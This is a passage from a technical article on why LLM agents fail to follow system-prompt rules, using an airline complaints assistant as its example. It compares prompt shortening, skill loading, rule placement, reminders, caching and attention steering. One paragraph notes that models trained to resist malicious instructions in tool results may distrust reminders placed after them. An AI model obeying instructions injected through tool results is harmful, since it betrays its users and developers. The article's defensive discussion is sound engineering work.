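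Khatri detected no difference in correctness between the three arrangements for either Claude Code or Codex. But the study had at most 17 tasks per agent and would have missed even a 30-point difference about 43% of the time.

### Better compliance or just lower cost?

For current models, there is much better evidence that shortening a prompt lowers cost than that it improves compliance. McMillan detected no effect of file length between 25 and 500 lines, and the strongest 2026 models can include thousands of required keywords in one report. Upsun and Anthropic found that quality stayed the same after they shortened their prompts.

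The number of rules that apply to the same answer probably still matters. In Eliav's tests, perfect answers became much rarer as the list grew from 10 rules to 40. Cutting 30 rules that apply to every reply should therefore help more than cutting 30 lines of background. The kind of rule may matter too. Willison (2026) notes in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* that long lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work.

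None of these studies cut a real agent's prompt and then measured compliance with the remaining rules. A developer can do this by comparing compliance with the late rules before and after the cut, using the same customer messages.

### Dividing the work among agents

The airline could split its long prompt among separate agents for complaints, bookings and refunds, each with only its own rules. Companies disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Upsun replaced four code reviewers with one, while Cloudflare launches up to seven specialised reviewers to avoid relying on one model with a huge, generic prompt.

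Upsun argues that sub-agents are worth their cost when they read different material. If four sub-agents review the same code change, each has to read it, so the company pays for the same reading four times. Upsun concedes that a dedicated security reviewer might do better where security is the main concern.

Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, merged each of three small teams of agents into a single agent that did the same steps in one model call. The single agents used 54% fewer tokens on average, and their accuracy differed from the teams' by −2 to +4 points. Li used GPT-4o mini, an older model, and on the programming task checked only whether the code had valid syntax. According to Li, separate agents are still necessary when they must work independently, keep information from each other, argue opposing sides or use different models.

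Splitting also creates handoffs, which require extra model sessions and messages and make it harder to trace a failure to its source (Stettler, Girardet and colleagues, 2026, *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*). For the airline, every handoff would also depend on a routing instruction, and the assistant already skips one routing instruction.

To settle the question for its own code reviewer, the food-delivery company DoorDash replays the same saved code changes through its production agent, versions of that agent with different models, and plain single-pass reviewers.

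### Loading rules on demand

Loading instructions on demand lets a single agent work without one long prompt. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes other material. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that only the skill's name and a short description start in the system prompt. The agent opens the full instructions when a task seems to call for them, and any further files after that.

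*Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) tested how much input splitting a skill saves, mostly with GPT-5.5. One version always included the full skill in the input. The other included a small core and let the model request the remaining sections. On three sets of tasks with skills of about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the second version reduced input by 36% to 73%. With a 2,000-token question-answering skill, it increased input by 48%, because the prompt urged the model to load sections first and the model made about two requests per question.

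Nakasuji detected no difference in task success, though the tests could have missed a small one. Permanently deleting six sections of a spreadsheet skill saved even more (56%), and the model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 80% with the full skill. But the test tasks may not have needed those sections, and a developer can't be sure that future requests won't need them.

Smaller models may also find the right instructions more easily this way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills*, hid a code in each skill and asked the model for the code from the relevant one. With 50 skills, Qwen3-14B succeeded 13% of the time when the input contained them all in full and 72% of the time when it chose from descriptions first, which also used 82% fewer tokens. But with 20 skills, the smaller Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 68% to 38% when it had to choose from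 descriptions first.

In these tests, the model was told to look for a skill, but a working agent has to notice for itself that it needs one. Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested whether a coding agent would do this by giving it a skill with documentation for features too new to be in the model's training data. The table gives the results from Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*.

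| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| The skill | 53% |
| The skill and an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation, always in the input | 100% |

In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill. An explicit instruction to open it raised usage to over 95%. The agent did better when the instruction told it to explore the project first than when the instruction only told it to open the skill.

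The index was also a form of loading on demand, since it only listed files for the agent to read. Vercel shortened it from 40 to 8 kilobytes without any loss. But with the index, the agent didn't first have to decide to open a skill. All the pass rates match whole numbers out of 19, so the test set was probably small. But in a separate test in *mimeo* (2026), the agent similarly opened the available skill in only 5 of 16 runs.

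### From 60 rules to 20

Suppose the airline's 12,000-token prompt consists of 60 rules of about 200 tokens each. The developer keeps 20 in the system prompt and moves the rest into three sets, for complaints (15 rules), booking changes (15) and refunds (10). With 150 tokens to describe the sets, the prompt shrinks to 4,150 tokens. When a customer complains, the assistant loads the complaint rules, which add 3,000 tokens, and has 35 rules in its input instead of 60.

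The record lookup has to stay in the system prompt because it applies to every reply. The routing rule has to stay too, since any message could contain a legal threat. The rating protocol can move to the complaints set, so that the model receives it shortly before having to use it rather than at the end of a long prompt.

For a single reply, Nakasuji's estimate of the average saving in input tokens comes to

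$$\text{saving} \approx U - (r-1)B - rT$$

Here $U$ is the average number of tokens in the rules the model leaves unloaded. $B$ is the length of the text that a second model call has to repeat, which for the airline is the always-loaded rules and the customer's message. $T$ is the size of the loading tool with its descriptions, and $r$ is the average number of model calls per reply. A reply takes two calls if the model loads a set first and one if it doesn't.

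Suppose 30% of messages need the complaints set, 30% the booking set, 20% the refunds set and the rest none. The assistant then avoids an average of 5,800 tokens of unused rules. Since 80% of messages need a second call, $r$ is 1.8. With a 200-token message, $B$ is 4,200 and $T$ is 150, so the second calls and the descriptions add an average of 3,630 tokens. The net saving is only 2,170 tokens out of 12,200, or about 18%. The saving grows in a long session because the program sends the shorter prompt with every call, but prompt caching already greatly reduces the cost of that repeated text.

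The new risk is that the assistant never loads the complaints set. If it loads the set with probability $q$ and then follows the rating protocol with probability $b$, it follows the protocol for a fraction $qb$ of complaints. If it followed the protocol 90% of the time with the full prompt and would follow it 97% of the time with the set loaded, splitting the prompt improves compliance only if the assistant loads the set for more than about 93% of complaints.

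| Chance that the assistant loads the set | Complaints rated correctly |
|---|---|
| 44%, as in Vercel's test without an instruction | 43% |
| 95%, as in Vercel's test with one | 92% |
| 100% | 97% |

The change helps only if the assistant loads the set for more than 93% of complaints. If it had already followed the protocol 96% of the time, a 95% loading rate would lower compliance even if the assistant always followed the protocol after loading the set.

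Overlapping sets of rules add to the risk. A customer who wants money back for a lost suitcase needs both the complaints and the refunds rules, and the assistant may stop after loading one. Li found that models chose less reliably between skills with similar descriptions, so each description should specify exactly which requests its set covers.

It's safer for the program to classify the message and load the complaints set itself than for the developer to instruct the assistant to load it before answering any complaint. That instruction would add another mandatory tool call, which is the kind of rule the assistant has been skipping.

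Another option is to let an agent use a tool only after it has loaded the instructions for that tool, as Stettler and colleagues do in Skilder, the product their company sells. In their simulated tests with six models, no forbidden tool call went through, although some models often failed to complete the loading steps. The airline could put its refund tool in the refunds set, so that the assistant couldn't issue a refund without the refund rules in its input. This wouldn't protect the rating protocol, because the assistant can answer a complaint without any special tool.

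Rules that the assistant loads are also easier to lose later, because they typically arrive as a tool result, which compaction can drop, while the system prompt stays intact. The program should therefore reload these rules after each compaction.

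## Putting critical instructions first, repeating them and adding reminders

If a rule has to stay in the system prompt, the developer can still move it. The most important instructions can go at the start of the prompt (front-loading), at the end, or at both. Another option is to have the program add a reminder just before the model acts.

### Four places for the same rule

Suppose the airline's record-lookup rule takes up 200 of the prompt's 12,000 tokens. The table shows how far the nearest copy of the rule would be from the point where the model starts writing.

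| Layout | Distance at the first reply (tokens) | After 60,000 more tokens | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12,000 | 72,000 | Primacy |
| Last | 200 | 60,200 | Recency |
| Both ends | 200 | 60,200 | Either bias |
| Reminder after the latest message | About 0 | About 0 | Recency, and a tendency to treat later messages as updates |

Putting a rule first should help if the model favours early items in a list, as many models did with the long keyword lists in IFScale. But it moves the rule 11,800 tokens further from where the model starts writing, so a model that favours recent text should be less likely to follow it. Only a few rules can come first, and when Zeng and colleagues put the hardest rules at the top, Llama 3 8B followed some of the easier ones less often.

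Putting the rule last suits short sessions and models that follow late rules better, but the advantage will probably fade as the conversation grows. It will probably also fail when an earlier instruction contradicts the rule, because models usually follow the first of two conflicting instructions in the same message.

Putting an instruction at both the start and end of the prompt makes sense when the developer doesn't know which position the model follows more reliably, or runs the same prompt on several models. In *The Compliance Gap*, repeating the instruction gave the highest compliance of the four placements. Repetition won't help if the model skips the instruction because it's unclear when it applies, and in a long session both copies are far from the latest messages.

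Of the three methods, only reminders keep a rule close to the latest messages throughout a session. They work only if the program selects the rule that applies at that point and the model treats the reminder as an instruction from the developer.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recommend

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advise developers on where to put content in a prompt, but their advice often covers different things. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide*. It also includes Schmid's advice for the same Google models from *Gemini 3 Prompting*, published on a personal site.

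| Source | What the advice concerns | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Documents and data of 20,000 tokens or more | Near the top, above the question, instructions and examples |
| OpenAI, for GPT-4.1 | Instructions that go with a long context | Before and after it, or before it if they appear only once |
| OpenAI, for GPT-5.5 | Sections of a complex prompt | Role and goal early, then constraints, output format and stopping rules |
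| Google Cloud | Critical restrictions, especially prohibitions | At the end of the instruction |
| Schmid | Role and behavioural constraints | In the system instruction or at the very top |
| Schmid | Instructions about a long document | After the document |

The companies disagree about where to put instructions relative to a long document. Anthropic recommends putting them below the document, whereas OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 did better with them above it. Google, like Anthropic, puts instructions or questions after the data, as Tom's Guide reported in *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide*. This advice would matter to the airline if the program attached a customer's 20,000-token booking history to a question, but it has little bearing on the order of the rules in the system prompt.

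Advice on where to put rules also conflicts, even for a single family of models. Google Cloud warns that Gemini 3 may drop prohibitions, format rules and word counts that appear too early in a complex request, while Schmid recommends putting behavioural constraints first. These recommendations are partly compatible if Google Cloud means the end of a single request and Schmid means standing rules. OpenAI's general rule of thumb is also to put instructions at the beginning.

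OpenAI and Anthropic give no figures for these comparisons. OpenAI does report that adding three reminders to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on a coding benchmark by close to 20%. The reminders were to keep going until the problem was solved, to use tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI recommends putting them at the start of an agent's prompt, but this result doesn't show whether putting them first helped.

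OpenAI's interface has a separate field for top-level instructions, which used to come before the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, models from GPT-6.2 onwards receive the contents of this field after the rest of the input. If the airline keeps its whole prompt there, switching to GPT-6.2 moves all 12,000 tokens from before the conversation to after it, without any edits to the text. In a session with 60,000 tokens of history, the last rule would go from 60,200 tokens away from where the model starts its reply to right next to it.

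To keep the old order, the developer has to put the prompt in a developer message at the start of the input. OpenAI recommends this so that reusable instructions are eligible for caching, but doesn't report how the change affects compliance. Running the same prompt both ways would show the developer how much the order affects compliance with the airline's rules.

### How much a closing reminder recovers

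Mittal's *Did You Forget What I Asked?* is the most direct test of a reminder. It started with 90 prompts that each contained a writing task and a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters. There were 15 kinds of rule, and code checked whether the models followed them.

Mittal then gave the models another task in two ways. In the plain version, the new task followed the original prompt. In the emphasized version, the rule came first under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION", followed by the new task and a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. The table shows compliance in the plain version, then in the emphasized one.

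| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original prompt) | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| Trivia question | 82% → 93% | 83% → 92% | 88% → 92% |
| Multiple-choice exam question | 82% → 95% | 77% → 92% | 86% → 93% |
| One maths problem | 84% → 95% | 79% → 92% | 82% → 90% |
| Three maths problems | 71% → 96% | 84% → 100% | 84% → 100% |
| Five maths problems | 67% → 93% | 72% → 100% | 70% → 98% |
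| News article to summarize | 78% → 98% | 79% → 100% | 87% → 100% |

Adding a task in the plain version lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points in every case. Compliance with the emphasized version averaged 13 to 18 points higher, depending on the model, and was always higher than with the original prompt, which had no added task.

Mittal describes the drop as forgetting, but some of it may come from ambiguity about what the rule covers. One prompt included instructions to write a song that ended with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then summarize a news article. o4-mini ended the song correctly and wrote the summary below it, which counted as a failure. Mittal examined 187 failures by hand, and 169 fall into categories where the model applied the rule to only part of its answer.

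The emphasized version also changed several other things. Mittal acknowledges that it added both a heading and a closing reminder, without testing them separately. It also stated the rule on its own and dropped the original writing task, leaving only one task and little ambiguity about what the rule covered. With a single added question, the answers were about half as long. A short trivia answer is easier to write in capitals than an essay, which could explain why compliance rose above its original level.

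In a further experiment, Mittal tested the closing reminder separately, combining one, two, three or five rules with zero, one or three maths problems and running each combination with and without the reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of answers that followed every rule by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. With only about 120 answers per model in each condition, chance could produce differences this small. The effect in individual combinations ranged from a loss of 30 points to a gain of 30, but each combination had only ten prompts.

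The formatting rules also lowered the models' exam scores by 6 to 10 points. The paper's most dramatic figure, a fall from 93% to 27% in o4-mini's maths accuracy, is less reliable because it compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule.

Mittal's study therefore provides good evidence that a clearly stated rule with a clear scope helps, but little evidence that a general closing reminder does. The rules were also in the user's message, and the prompts averaged fewer than 900 tokens, so the test doesn't show how much a reminder would recover after 60,000 tokens of conversation.

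### Reminders during a session

OpenAI and Anthropic both now let a program add an instruction at the end of the input for a single request. OpenAI recommends using its top-level field for this. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that a program can append a system message to the conversation and mark it to disappear once a later user message arrives.

Tool results count as user messages here, so an agent's program has to send the reminder again after each one. The old copies stay in the stored conversation, but the model no longer receives them and they cost nothing. Without this feature, the model could receive hundreds of identical reminders in a session with hundreds of tool calls. Pydantic AI Harness, a toolkit for building agents, can also limit reminders by adding them at fixed intervals or only when code detects that one is needed.

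Anthropic recommends stating a fact in reminder messages rather than ordering Claude to override the user, because Claude is trained to resist instructions that seem to work against the user. For example, if a customer tells the assistant to skip the record lookup, "No record lookup has followed the latest message" should work better than "Ignore what the customer said."

Some models may also ignore a reminder because of where it appears. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist malicious instructions hidden in tool results. As a side effect, they can treat a system message right after a tool result as untrusted text. Anthropic still recommends placing reminders there for these models, so developers using them should check that the reminders work.

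A program that can detect a missing lookup can usually do the lookup itself, which is more reliable than reminding the model. Reminders are more useful when a rule requires judgement, such as recognizing a legal threat or applying the rating protocol's criteria.

### Why a stable beginning is cheaper

According to OpenAI, prompt caching saves the intermediate values that a model computes for each token in the prefix, the unchanged beginning of the input. If one word changes near the top, the model has to process everything after it again.

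On GPT-6.2, writing a prefix to the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price, and reading it costs 0.05 times. If $L$ is the length of the prefix in tokens and $N$ requests use it before it expires, the cost in ordinary input tokens is

$$C = L\,[1.25 + 0.05\,(N-1)]$$

For 100 requests with the airline's 12,000-token prompt, this comes to 74,400 tokens, compared with 1.2 million without caching. A fresh 100-token reminder at the end of each request would add 10,000 tokens. If the program instead put each customer's name on the first line, it would lose nearly all the saving.

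Moving the critical rules to the top of the prompt requires only one new cache entry, as long as they stay there. Putting a different rule at the top for each customer would be expensive because each version would need its own entry, so a rule that applies only to the current request should go at the end.

Rewriting the top of the prompt during a session also causes OpenAI's interface to drop the reasoning that GPT-6.2 saved from earlier turns. OpenAI warns that the model may then repeat work and give worse answers. Appending a new message instead avoids this.

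### When copies disagree or every rule is critical

If a rule appears twice, someone will eventually update only one copy. If the airline changes its rating scale from 1–5 to 1–10 at the top of the prompt but leaves the old scale at the bottom, it would be hard to predict which one the model will use. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in a message, while OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 tended to follow the one closer to the end. Anthropic ranks a later system message above an earlier one.

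Better models may still have trouble when two copies of an instruction disagree. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following long instructions but more sensitive to unclear or conflicting guidance, which may cause it to pause and leave work unfinished. Developers can keep the copies identical by having the program insert both from the same source. Alternatively, a reminder can name the rule without repeating its details.

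Emphasis has a similar limit. If 3 of 60 rules are marked CRITICAL, the label sets them apart, but if all 60 are marked, the label no longer shows which matter most. No study discussed here tested this by varying the share of marked rules.

Using less emphasis has more direct support. Anthropic reports that wording such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 call tools too often. OpenAI recommends that GPT-5.5 prompts reserve words like ALWAYS and NEVER for rules with no exceptions. For the airline, that would include the lookup before every reply. Explaining a rule can also help the model apply it correctly. Anthropic gives the example of telling the model not to use ellipses because a text-to-speech engine can't pronounce them.

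### One prompt before and after

The airline's prompt might originally look like this:

```text
You are the complaints assistant for an airline.
Answer every question immediately. Be warm and brief.

[about 11,400 tokens on baggage, delays, refunds and tone]

IMPORTANT: Rate every complaint for severity, cost and urgency.
CRITICAL: You MUST ALWAYS check the customer's record.
VERY IMPORTANT: Legal issues go to a human.
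```

A revised version could begin with the three procedures:

```text
You are the complaints assistant for an airline.

After each customer message, before you reply:
1. Call get_record with the customer number. If you don't have
   the number, ask for it and do nothing else.
2. If the message is a complaint, call save_rating with severity,
   cost and urgency, in that order, each from 1 to 5.
   [what each score means]
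3. If the customer threatens legal action, call transfer_to_legal
   instead of replying. A passing mention of a lawyer is not a
   threat.

[the other rules, with tone last]
```

After each customer message, the program would add a short reminder, such as "Steps 1 to 3 are still open for this message." When the lookup result arrives, the program could send a new reminder that mentions only steps 2 and 3.

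The evidence for these changes varies a lot.

| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moving the three rules to the top | Mixed. Some models do better on early rules and others on late ones, and McMillan detected no effect |
| Removing "Answer every question immediately" | Fairly strong. Laddha and colleagues found that models usually followed the earlier of two contradictory lines |
| Naming the tools, order and scores | Fairly strong. DeepSeek V3.2 did much better when Schabert and Peters spelled out procedures in this way |
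| Removing the capitals and warnings | Moderate. Schabert and Peters found that words like MUST made almost no difference by themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic advise using fewer of them |
| Saying what to do without a customer number | Based on experience. OpenAI has seen models invent details when told to call a tool before every reply |
| Defining a legal threat | Plausible but untested |
| Adding a short reminder | Weak. The closing reminder in *Did You Forget What I Asked?* gained only 2 to 6 points on average |

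Putting critical instructions first has some of the weakest support in the table. To test the order by itself, the developer should compare two versions with the new wording and no reminder, one with the three rules at the top and the other with them at the bottom. If both do equally well, the developer can keep the original order.

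## Long-context models and changes to attention

If the airline's assistant keeps skipping the record lookup wherever the rule is placed in the prompt, the developer can try another model or, with an open model, change how its attention works. "Long context" can refer to how much text fits in a model's window, how well the model finds facts in that text, or how well it obeys standing rules as the window fills. The airline needs a model that keeps obeying its rules, but most published scores measure how well models find facts.

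### How much text fits

The leading models hardly differ in window size. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5 each have a window of 1 million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, respectively. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. The airline's 72,200-token session would fill less than a tenth of any of these windows. The rules already fit, so a larger window alone won't make the assistant follow them.

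A larger context window delays compaction. A program that compacts at 90% of the window would do so at 180,000 tokens with a 200,000-token window and at 900,000 with a million-token one. Instructions that a customer gives during the conversation therefore keep their original wording for longer. The delay makes no difference to the system prompt, which survives compaction anyway.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes another way to preserve such instructions. In Codex, the model can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for requirements missing from the notes.

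Filling a longer context window also costs more. GPT-6.2 Astra's input price is $8 per million tokens, but the price doubles for all input tokens in a request that has more than 272,000 of them. Without caching, 270,000 input tokens would cost $2.16 and 300,000 would cost $4.80.

### How well models find facts

The classic test of long-context models hides one sentence, the needle, in a long text, and the model must answer a question about it. In 2024, the benchmark RULER added harder tasks, such as following a chain of references through the text. Many models' scores fell well before the text reached their advertised length limits.

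Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) also found that all 18 models it tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, became less reliable as the input grew. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in shorter inputs, but its tests changed the length of the input while keeping the task the same. The researchers tried the needle in 11 positions and found that position made no notable difference.

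Two of Chroma's other results seem more relevant to rules. Accuracy fell faster with length when the needle and the question had little meaning in common. It also fell when the text contained a sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong, and four such sentences lowered it more than one did. Both conditions may well apply to a rule in a system prompt, since it often has little in common with the customer's message and sits among dozens of similar-looking rules.

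One of the tests appeared to favour early text. The models had to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word with one different word among them, and they placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the start. Primacy could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that later positions give the model more chances to miscount. To put the odd word in place 4,000, a model must first write exactly 3,999 copies of the other word.

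#### Eliav's invented encyclopedia

Eliav's Experiment 2 tested five newer models on an encyclopedia of 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, which could not have been in their training data. Eliav gave the models extracts of roughly 2,000 to 512,000 tokens in four formats and asked for single facts, such as the name of a star. On extracts of up to 64,000 tokens, every model answered at least 98% of these questions correctly in every format.

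Beyond that length, the results varied by model and format. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 82% to 87% correctly when the text was in Markdown, prose or tables, but only 38% when it was in plain text. The plain version was the shortest of the four, at about 94,000 tokens, so length can't explain the gap. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 67% to 87%, depending on the format, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 93% to 100%. Eliav's summary that recall "degrades sharply" after 64,000 to 128,000 tokens therefore doesn't fit every model.

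Eliav also asked questions with a false premise, such as whether a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. The models rarely agreed with the wrong number but often declined to answer. The table shows how often they declined.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
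| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

Refusals generally rose as the text approached each model's maximum input length, though less smoothly than Eliav implies with "0% to 79-90%". Sonnet 5, the source of the 79%, already refused 15% of the questions at the shortest length.

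Haiku's result at 64,000 tokens is the most relevant to standing rules. Haiku found nearly all the facts that Eliav asked for directly, but it refused 70% of the time when asked to check a claim against the same text, even though the extract filled at most about half of its 200,000-token window. Its near-perfect recall didn't carry over to a slightly different use of the text, and applying a standing rule to a customer's complaint without being prompted is a much bigger change of task.

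Some of Sonnet 5's recall errors at the longest length were also refusals. With the Markdown version, three out of four of its wrong answers were statements that there wasn't enough information. A developer who checks only for invented facts would miss these refusals, because no model made up a fact that wasn't in the encyclopedia.

#### Scores for current models

Retrieval has improved quickly since then, at least on MRCR v2. In this test, a conversation contains many similar requests, and the model must return, for example, the answer to the third one of a certain kind. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reported scores on the hardest common version, which has eight similar requests, for three models with million-token windows. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and a million, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at a million. OpenAI reports 73.8%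 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra in the same range as GPT-5.4.

GraphWalks is a harder test in which the model receives a long list of links between meaningless codes and has to search outwards from one of them, step by step. The table shows scores from Google DeepMind for inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens. The model loses marks for leaving out correct codes and for including wrong ones.

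| Model | GraphWalks score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 84.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |

GPT-6 Astra is nearly perfect on MRCR but far from perfect on GraphWalks, so a model's long-context ability varies by task. Part of the difference may come from the size of the graph rather than the length of the input. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a bigger graph, which is harder to search.

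Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. According to Agentpedia, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1% at 256,000 tokens and 79.4% at a million in Anthropic's own tests. Google's score of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, a later and closely related model, is lower than both, which suggests that the companies ran the test differently. The figures are also for slightly older versions than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

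### How well models obey rules as the window fills

*Context-CoT* (2026) observes that long-context benchmarks mainly test reading comprehension and retrieval. MRCR and GraphWalks, the only long-context benchmarks in OpenAI's and Google's tables, fit that description.

McMillan cites two benchmarks of instruction following in long inputs, LIFBench and LongGenBench. Both report that models follow instructions less well as the input gets longer and the instructions get more complex. These benchmarks predate the current models, so they don't show how large the problem is now.

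According to OpenAI, earlier models sometimes treated a user's new message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. The company says GPT-6 Astra can take in the new message without dropping those constraints, but it gives no figure for this. The claim is also about constraints on a user's task, not rules in a developer's system prompt.

A developer can test separately whether a model has trouble finding a rule or obeying it. The developer makes two copies of a session with 60,000 tokens of history, then asks in one what the assistant must do before each reply and sends an ordinary complaint in the other. If the assistant states the rule correctly in the first copy but skips the required lookup in the second, a model with better retrieval scores may not help. McMillan found a similar gap in Claude Code, which sometimes broke the comment rule even in sessions where it had mentioned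 the rule.

Comparing two models takes at least two lengths. The compliance rates in this example are invented.

| Model | At the start of a session | After 60,000 tokens | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 92% | 80% | 12 points |
| Candidate A | 97% | 85% | 12 points |
| Candidate B | 93% | 91% | 2 points |

Candidate A follows the rule more often than the current model, but its compliance drops by the same amount as the session gets longer. Candidate B is only slightly better than the current model at the start of a session but much better later. A is the better choice for an airline whose customers send two messages each, and B for one with day-long sessions. Testing at a single session length would not have shown this difference.

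### Subtracting the positional part of attention

A developer who runs an open model can also alter its attention directly. The best-documented method comes from *Found in the Middle* (Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the 2023 question-answering experiment with Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters. Vicuna gave more attention to passages at the start and end of the input than to those in the middle, even after the researchers shuffled the passages. In 74% of the cases they examined where the model had missed an answer in the middle, the passage it seemed to have used instead was in the half that received more attention.

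The researchers assume that the attention on a passage $x$ in place $k$ is the sum of two parts, one for its relevance and one for its place:

$$\text{Attn}(x,k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \text{noise}$$

To measure the bias, they put a meaningless dummy passage in the same place. Its relevance is the same everywhere, so any change in the attention it receives must come from the place. Subtracting one measurement from the other removes the bias:

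$$\text{Attn}(x,k) - \text{Attn}(\text{dummy},k) \approx \text{rel}(x) - \text{rel}(\text{dummy})$$

Suppose the first passage receives 6 units of attention and the tenth receives 3, while a dummy passage receives 5 in the first position and 1 in the tenth. Subtracting the dummy's attention leaves 1 and 2, so the tenth passage is more relevant even though it received half as much attention.

While the model writes its answer, the method then rescales the attention on each passage to match its corrected value. It does this with a softmax, the same operation that turns attention scores into weights, and keeps the total attention on the passages the same. A temperature setting determines how strongly the most relevant passages dominate.

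The assumption that the two parts add up is crude, but it predicted the order of attention differences fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.76. With 20 passages and the answer in the middle, the corrected attention values ranked the right passage in the top three 68% of the time, compared with 21% for the original values. So the model often had enough information to identify the right passage, but the effect of position obscured it.

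The correction raised accuracy by 6 to 15 percentage points when the answer was in the middle. It helped in 22 of 24 cases across two models, two sets of questions and various positions. But Hsieh and colleagues warn that removing position bias can do harm where the bias suits the task. In a chat, for example, the latest message usually should get more attention. The method also needs extra model runs in proportion to the number of passages. If the airline treated each of its 60 rules as a passage, calibrating one input would take roughly 60 extra runs.

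The gain also seems unlikely to carry over to rules. Taking attention from the other 19 passages did no harm, but taking it from other rules could. The researchers put the question both before and after the passages, an advantage a system prompt lacks.

### Raising attention on marked instructions

A developer can mark the relevant text instead of estimating which text is relevant. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced PASTA (post-hoc attention steering), which works in two stages. The first selects which attention heads to change. PASTA steers one head at a time, measures the model's performance on small sets of training tasks, and keeps the heads that rank near the top on every task.

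The second stage happens while the model writes. In the chosen heads, PASTA multiplies the attention on all unmarked text by a small number $\alpha$ and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If the marked text had a share $s$ of a head's attention, its new share is

$$s' = \frac{s}{s + \alpha(1-s)}$$

With the recommended $\alpha$ of 0.01, a rule's share of a head's attention would rise from 2% to 67%. The share for everything else, including the customer's message, would fall from 98% to 33%. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 would raise the rule's share to only 17%.

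Such a strong setting can make instruction following worse. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) applied PASTA with the recommended value to 50 heads, and scores dropped on IFEval, a standard test of instructions that code can check. But the heads may have been a poor choice, because IFEval had no training set and the researchers selected the heads using a few examples they had written themselves.

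Finding the heads is also slow because it takes one run of the model per example, layer and head. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads needs 102,400 runs for 100 examples. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), which proposes a successor called SEKA, reports search times of about two hours for PASTA and one to two minutes for SEKA.

SpotLight, another successor, avoids the search by steering every head. As *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it adds just enough to the attention scores of the marked text to give that text a minimum share of the total. To raise a share from $s$ to a target $\psi$, the amount to add is

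$$b = \ln\frac{\psi\,(1-s)}{s\,(1-\psi)}$$

Raising a rule's share of attention from 2% to 10% requires adding about 1.7 to its attention scores before the softmax. This is a weaker adjustment than PASTA's default. A rule that already has its minimum share needs no change.

AutoPASTA, described in *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024), lets the model choose what to mark. The model first names the key information for a question, a program finds the closest matching sentence in the text, and the model answers again with its attention steered towards that sentence. For the airline, this could reproduce the original failure, because a model that overlooks the record lookup when it answers may also overlook it when choosing what to mark.

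Marking the lookup rule every time would be safer, since that rule applies to every reply. Marking the routing rule every time is riskier, because a model that attends heavily to a rule about transfers might transfer customers who haven't threatened anything. If the developer marks all 60 rules, none gains attention relative to the others, just as when every rule is in capital letters.

More attention to an instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. In the attention sink, for example, models attend heavily to the first tokens even when those tokens carry little meaning. Methods that steer attention also have fewer layers to act on in designs such as Kimi K3, which uses ordinary attention in only some of its layers.

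Calibration and steering both require access to the model's calculations while it runs. A developer can use them with an open-weight model on their own servers, but not with Claude, GPT or Gemini through an ordinary interface.

### Training on different positions

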